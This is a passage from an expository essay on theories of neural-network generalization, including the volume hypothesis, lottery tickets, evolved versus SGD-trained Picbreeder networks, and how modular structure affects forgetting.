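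Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether SGD reaches the same solutions as random sampling, in the same proportions. They used tasks with two categories and counted two networks as the same if their labels matched on every test example. For each set-up they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks, stopped each one as soon as it got all the training examples right, and counted how often each set of test labels came up. For random sampling, they estimated the proportions with Gaussian processes instead of drawing networks. This mathematical approximation becomes exact as a network's layers become infinitely wide.

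The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for several variants of SGD and on several standard datasets, including handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. Solutions that fitted the training data differed in probability by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the most probable ones were simple and made few mistakes on the test examples. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalize mainly because random weights that fit the data are very likely to implement simple functions. They attribute only smaller differences to SGD's own biases.

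This is strong evidence for a volume-based explanation, and it counts somewhat against the picture of craters and valleys. kh's two craters were equally large, but ten times as many starting points ended up in one because a valley led into it. Such differences evidently don't overturn the ranking by volume on these tasks, but they could still exist, since a tenfold discrepancy is easy to miss among probabilities that vary so much. The comparison also covers only the labels that networks give, so two networks that give the same labels count as the same solution even if their circuits are entirely different.

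### Sampling real networks

Guess and check with real networks soon takes too many tries to be practical. A network that labels two-category examples by coin toss gets 32 of them right about once in 4.3 billion tries. With 600 examples in ten categories, random guessing succeeds once in 10^600 tries. Random networks tend to compute simple functions, so they do better than this on simple tasks, but in 2024 Peleg and Hein still used at most 32 training examples. Their randomly drawn networks did worse on new examples than networks trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues used a method from molecular physics to estimate volumes for larger training sets, and their results mostly supported the volume-based explanation.

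Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They used small image classifiers in which every weight is either +1 or −1. The smallest has 75,958 parameters, so it has about 10^22,866 possible settings. They explored these settings with a random walk that flipped a few weights at a time, rather than drawing each setting independently. As they went, they kept a running estimate of how common each combination of training and test accuracy was. If a move led to a combination that seemed a thousand times as common as the current one, they accepted it only one time in a thousand. Each visit also raised the estimate for the combination visited. Once the walk spent about equal time on every combination, the estimates gave their relative volumes. The longest calculation took 645 hours.

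For the smallest network, the table compares gradient descent's test accuracy with the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training examples.

| Training examples | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

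The gap generally shrank as the training set grew, and Pakman and colleagues see this as a way to reconcile the earlier results. But gradient descent did better in every comparison, and on the digits the gap grew when measured as a ratio. The typical random solution made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. Networks with binary weights may also behave differently from ordinary ones.

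In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) studied matrix factorization, a task in which a network builds a table of numbers by multiplying smaller tables together. They proved that guess and check generalizes worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper.

Researchers disagree partly about what the hypothesis claims. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) defines it as the idea that, apart from the loss, the relative volumes of neighbourhoods in weight space mainly determine which networks gradient descent produces. Pakman and colleagues instead ask whether good solutions fill most of the volume that fits the training data. They argue that this property can't be a basic explanation, because whether a solution is good depends on the true rule as well as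 on the network. If the same training examples came from a more complicated rule, the same large region of simple solutions would generalize badly. They regard the preference for simple functions as more fundamental.

Volume in parameter space may determine which of the solutions that fit the data is most likely, but training still needs a downhill route to reach any of them in a reasonable time. A large region may also be easier to reach from many directions, so agreement between SGD and random sampling doesn't show that training skipped the intermediate steps.

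### Simple forms that many genomes produce

In 2022, Iain Johnston, Ard Louis (who also worked with Mingard) and colleagues proposed a volume-based explanation in biology. They argued that simple and symmetric forms are common in living things partly because so many genotypes produce them. Their examples included protein complexes and the folded shapes of RNA.

Suppose a genome has 30 positions with two possible letters each. A symmetric form might need particular letters at only 10 positions, because the same instructions build both halves, while an irregular form needs them at 20. About a million genomes then produce the symmetric form and 1,024 produce the irregular one. Random mutation will produce the symmetric form roughly a thousand times as often, even if symmetry brings no advantage. Selection can act only on forms that have already appeared, and simple ones tend to appear first.

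A regular structure can therefore arise without selection favouring regularity, and the same may be true of regular circuits in networks. But this explanation becomes weaker as a structure needs more specific information. If the irregular form needed specific letters at all 30 positions, only one genome in a billion would produce it. The eye is closer to that case, and biologists still need selection among many small improvements to explain it.

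### Lottery tickets

Another possibility is that circuits are present in the random starting weights, and training only has to pick them out. This idea came from experiments Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin published in 2018. They trained a network, removed the connections with the smallest weights, and reset the remaining weights to their original random values. The resulting subnetwork, often less than a fifth of the full size, could train alone to about the same accuracy. With new random weights it did worse, as in the experiments kh cited. Frankle and Carbin called such subnetworks winning lottery tickets.

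The winning subnetwork still has to train, and as a commenter on *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* points out, it may end up with different weights from those it had in the full network. The experiments don't show what many readers took them to show, that a subnetwork is already decent at the task before training, which then strengthens it and weakens the rest. Frankle and colleagues later found that in larger networks, resetting the weights to their starting values often fails, while resetting them to values from slightly later in training works. Something important therefore happens early in training.

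Researchers have also obtained useful networks without changing any weights. According to the same discussion, one experiment reached 65 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, by choosing which random connections to keep. But this choice is itself a powerful form of training, since a network with 1,000 connections contains about 10^301 possible subnetworks.

Removing connections also changes what a unit computes. Suppose a unit adds up 100 independent signals with equal weights, and only two of the signals help to recognize dogs. Its output has a correlation of 0.14 with the sum of those two. Removing the other 98 connections raises the correlation to 1. The random network contained the connections needed for a dog detector, but the unit became one only when the others were removed. The essay's author argues that if no unit in the hidden subnetwork responds to dogs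 while the other connections are active, gradient descent would not particularly tend to strengthen that subnetwork.

The author proposes a different meaning for "tickets". If each weight moves only slightly, the change in the network's output is close to a sum, over all weights, of

(change in the weight) × (slope of the output with respect to that weight at the start).

The starting weights fix the slopes, so training determines only how the weights change. The approximation is poor for the two-weight network. If *a* and *b* start at 0.5, it predicts that raising both to 1.25 gives an output of 1, but the real output is 1.56. The approximation is much better for a wide network. If the output is the sum of 10,000 such products, moving each weight by 0.0001 in the right direction raises the output by 1, and the prediction is off by at most 0.0001.

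In this limit, training selects from a fixed set of features. The units hardly change, so they don't learn to detect anything new, and a commenter notes that such models therefore can't explain how features are learned. The same is true of the Gaussian processes that Mingard and colleagues used, which can predict a network's answers fairly well on modest tasks but don't show how circuits form.

Selection is plausible for very simple parts, such as an edge detector, which a random unit might roughly implement by chance. Nanda and colleagues' explanation of induction heads involves both selection and construction, because random weights supply faint versions of the parts and training strengthens them and fits them together. Selection alone does not easily explain the large changes that researchers measure inside networks during training.

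### Changing goals and costly connections

Training could build circuits without making them from separate, reusable parts. Two experiments with artificial evolution suggest conditions under which such parts appear.

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small logic circuits with four inputs. One goal was to detect whether *x* differs from *y* and *z* differs from *w*. The other was to detect whether at least one of these pairs differs. Switching goals changes the correct output for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, but a circuit with a separate part for each pair can adapt by replacing only the part that combines them. When the goals alternated, evolution produced circuits with such parts, and they adapted quickly after each switch. Circuits evolved under a single fixed goal solved the task but usually lacked such separate parts.

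Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson reported in 2013 that networks can evolve separate circuits even when their goals don't change. They evolved networks to recognize patterns on the left and right halves of a small artificial retina. Selection for accuracy alone produced tangled networks. When selection also penalized connections, a connection between the halves had to bring enough benefit to outweigh its penalty. Evolution then produced separate circuits for the two halves, and these networks adapted better to new tasks.

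Both experiments used tasks that divide neatly into parts, so they don't show how modular a circuit for a messier task would be. But they found that a network can solve a task made of separate parts without developing separate parts itself. Michaud and colleagues found something similar with gradient descent. Unrelated skills shared neurons until a penalty on groups of weights separated them.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

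*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared evolved and trained networks more directly. The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the site produced the next generation by mutating the small networks that generated the chosen images. Mutations could change weights or add units and connections, so the networks started simple and grew. Visitors had no set goal, so someone breeding pictures of eggs could switch to teapots if one appeared.

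Each network draws a single image. It takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre as input and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole image. Researchers can also plot the activity of any unit inside the network across all the pixels, which lets them see every intermediate step as an image.

Kumar and colleagues took an evolved network that draws a skull and rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a network with the same layout from random weights, using SGD, to draw the same skull. The two images look identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and some units correspond to the outline, the eyes or the mouth. In the SGD-trained network, the units show irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only at the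 output, after 12 layers.

Changing one weight at a time shows why this might matter. In the evolved network, varying one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and varying another makes an eye wink. In the trained network, varying a single weight distorts the skull in ways that make no sense as changes to a face. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to show, but they also published the full set.

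They call the trained network's organization fractured because it handles one regularity, such as symmetry, with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled because features that should vary separately affect one another. For example, changing a person's hair colour in an image might also change the trees behind them. The opposite is a unified, factored representation, in which each regularity appears once and independent features stay separate.

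The difference may come from the steps that led to each network. The skull's ancestors became symmetric between generations 20 and 36, then began to look like faces, and later became a skull, so each stage could build on the symmetry it inherited. SGD trained its network to produce the skull from the start, and learning the left and right sides separately lowered the loss just as well. Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have a similar problem when they learn arithmetic and calculus at the same time. They need some arithmetic for calculus before they have learned the general skill reliably, so training may reinforce a second, narrower version of it.

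### How far the skull generalizes

People chose the parents on Picbreeder, and people like symmetry. They may also have kept images whose offspring varied in interesting ways. Kumar and colleagues largely accept this and treat it as part of the explanation. Woolley and Stanley had earlier used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without human choices, and the resulting networks were considerably larger than the originals. So comparing Picbreeder networks with SGD-trained ones doesn't show that evolution builds better circuits than gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues expect other methods that pursue one fixed objective to produce fractured networks too, and they leave open whether using SGD differently would avoid them.

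Training on a single picture also does little to make the network learn what skulls have in common, because nothing in the data requires both eyes to change together. Kumar and colleagues agree that training on many skulls might unify the network, perhaps through something like grokking, but think it might equally lower the loss by adding more patches. They left that experiment for future work. They also argue that data will always be sparse at the frontiers of knowledge.

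Another objection is that the trained network's order may be visible only in combinations of units, which is where Gorton found missing curve detectors. Kumar and colleagues examined combinations of units and also changed the weights in random directions, but the network trained to produce the skull image still looked disorganized.

The networks are tiny, and the evidence from large models is indirect. GPT-3, an early large language model, could add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. That fits the idea of separate circuits for counting different things. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, which could mean that training had unified the circuits or merely covered more cases. The skulls show that outputs reveal little about internal organization, so neither correct answers nor a few wrong ones can settle the question. Kumar and colleagues'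 better evidence comes from circuit studies, which found that a model trained on Othello moves relied on many narrow rules about particular squares. This also fits the low-hanging fruit researchers' expectation of many shallow circuits.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, show that gradient descent can produce more regular networks if the loss rewards regularity. They train a second network to compress the main network's internal activity through a narrow bottleneck, and penalize the main network for activity the second one can't reconstruct. With this penalty, a network trained to draw a Picbreeder butterfly developed much more regular units, and a two-layer transformer learning division modulo 97 grokked in about a twelfth as many training steps as one with weight decay alone, not counting the second network's steps.

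This suggests that the disorder comes from what training rewards rather than from gradient descent itself. But Kumar and colleagues warn that compression does not guarantee good organization, since the most compact description of a skull may have no separate control for the mouth. The experiments by Sheppard and colleagues are also still small, and two of the original skull researchers took part, so this work is not much larger or more independent than the original.

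### Whether later training can reuse a circuit

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested a practical consequence of the skull comparison. A small function shows the idea. Suppose a network computes

*k* × (*p* × ReLU(*x*) + *q* × ReLU(−*x*)),

with all three weights equal to 1, so that its output is the size of *x* without its sign. If training on positive inputs alone lowers the slope to 0.25, *k* and *p* get equal pushes and both fall to 0.5. The slope for negative inputs falls to 0.5 too, because both sides use *k*. With *k* fixed at 1, only *p* would change and the negative side would learn nothing. Sharing a weight carries part of the new lesson over, though gradient descent doesn't confine the change to the shared weight.

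Lehman and Stanley trained networks alternately on an original pattern and a variation of it, using only part of the input range, and measured how well the rest of the original survived. For the skull, for example, they trained only on a region around the mouth as it opened and closed. After 30 rounds, the evolved network still drew a recognizable skull, while the face drawn by the SGD network had degraded. They searched over several SGD designs and reported the best.

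The advantage depended on whether the new task fit the way the network was organized. When the variation was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, both kinds of network forgot a lot. In the simpler experiments, networks designed by hand around symmetry forgot more than trained ones when the new pattern was a sawtooth. They forgot little only when the slope changed in five or more small stages. Trained networks forgot much less when the task was to rescale the whole output, which any such network can do easily.

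Most of the skull variations used as targets came from changing one weight in the evolved network, which seems to give that network an advantage. To address this, Lehman and Stanley tested new targets from an image-editing model, including a smaller nose. The evolved network still did better, though not every target worked equally well. The weight that had produced the open mouth was also not among those that changed most during training. Forgetting increased each time they added spare units to the evolved networks. Gradient descent apparently used the spare units to build local fixes instead of adjusting the shared structure.

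A trained circuit can therefore form through useful steps and still be hard to reuse. Every patch that brought the SGD skull closer to its target lowered the loss, and the route-based explanation requires only that. The evolved skull's intermediate stages were also useful, but people had selected them as pictures in their own right, and symmetry was useful in many of them. Reuse probably depends on whether a part served several purposes during training. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 feed circuits for many kinds of object, which shows that ordinary SGD can produce widely shared parts when the training data contain many uses for them.
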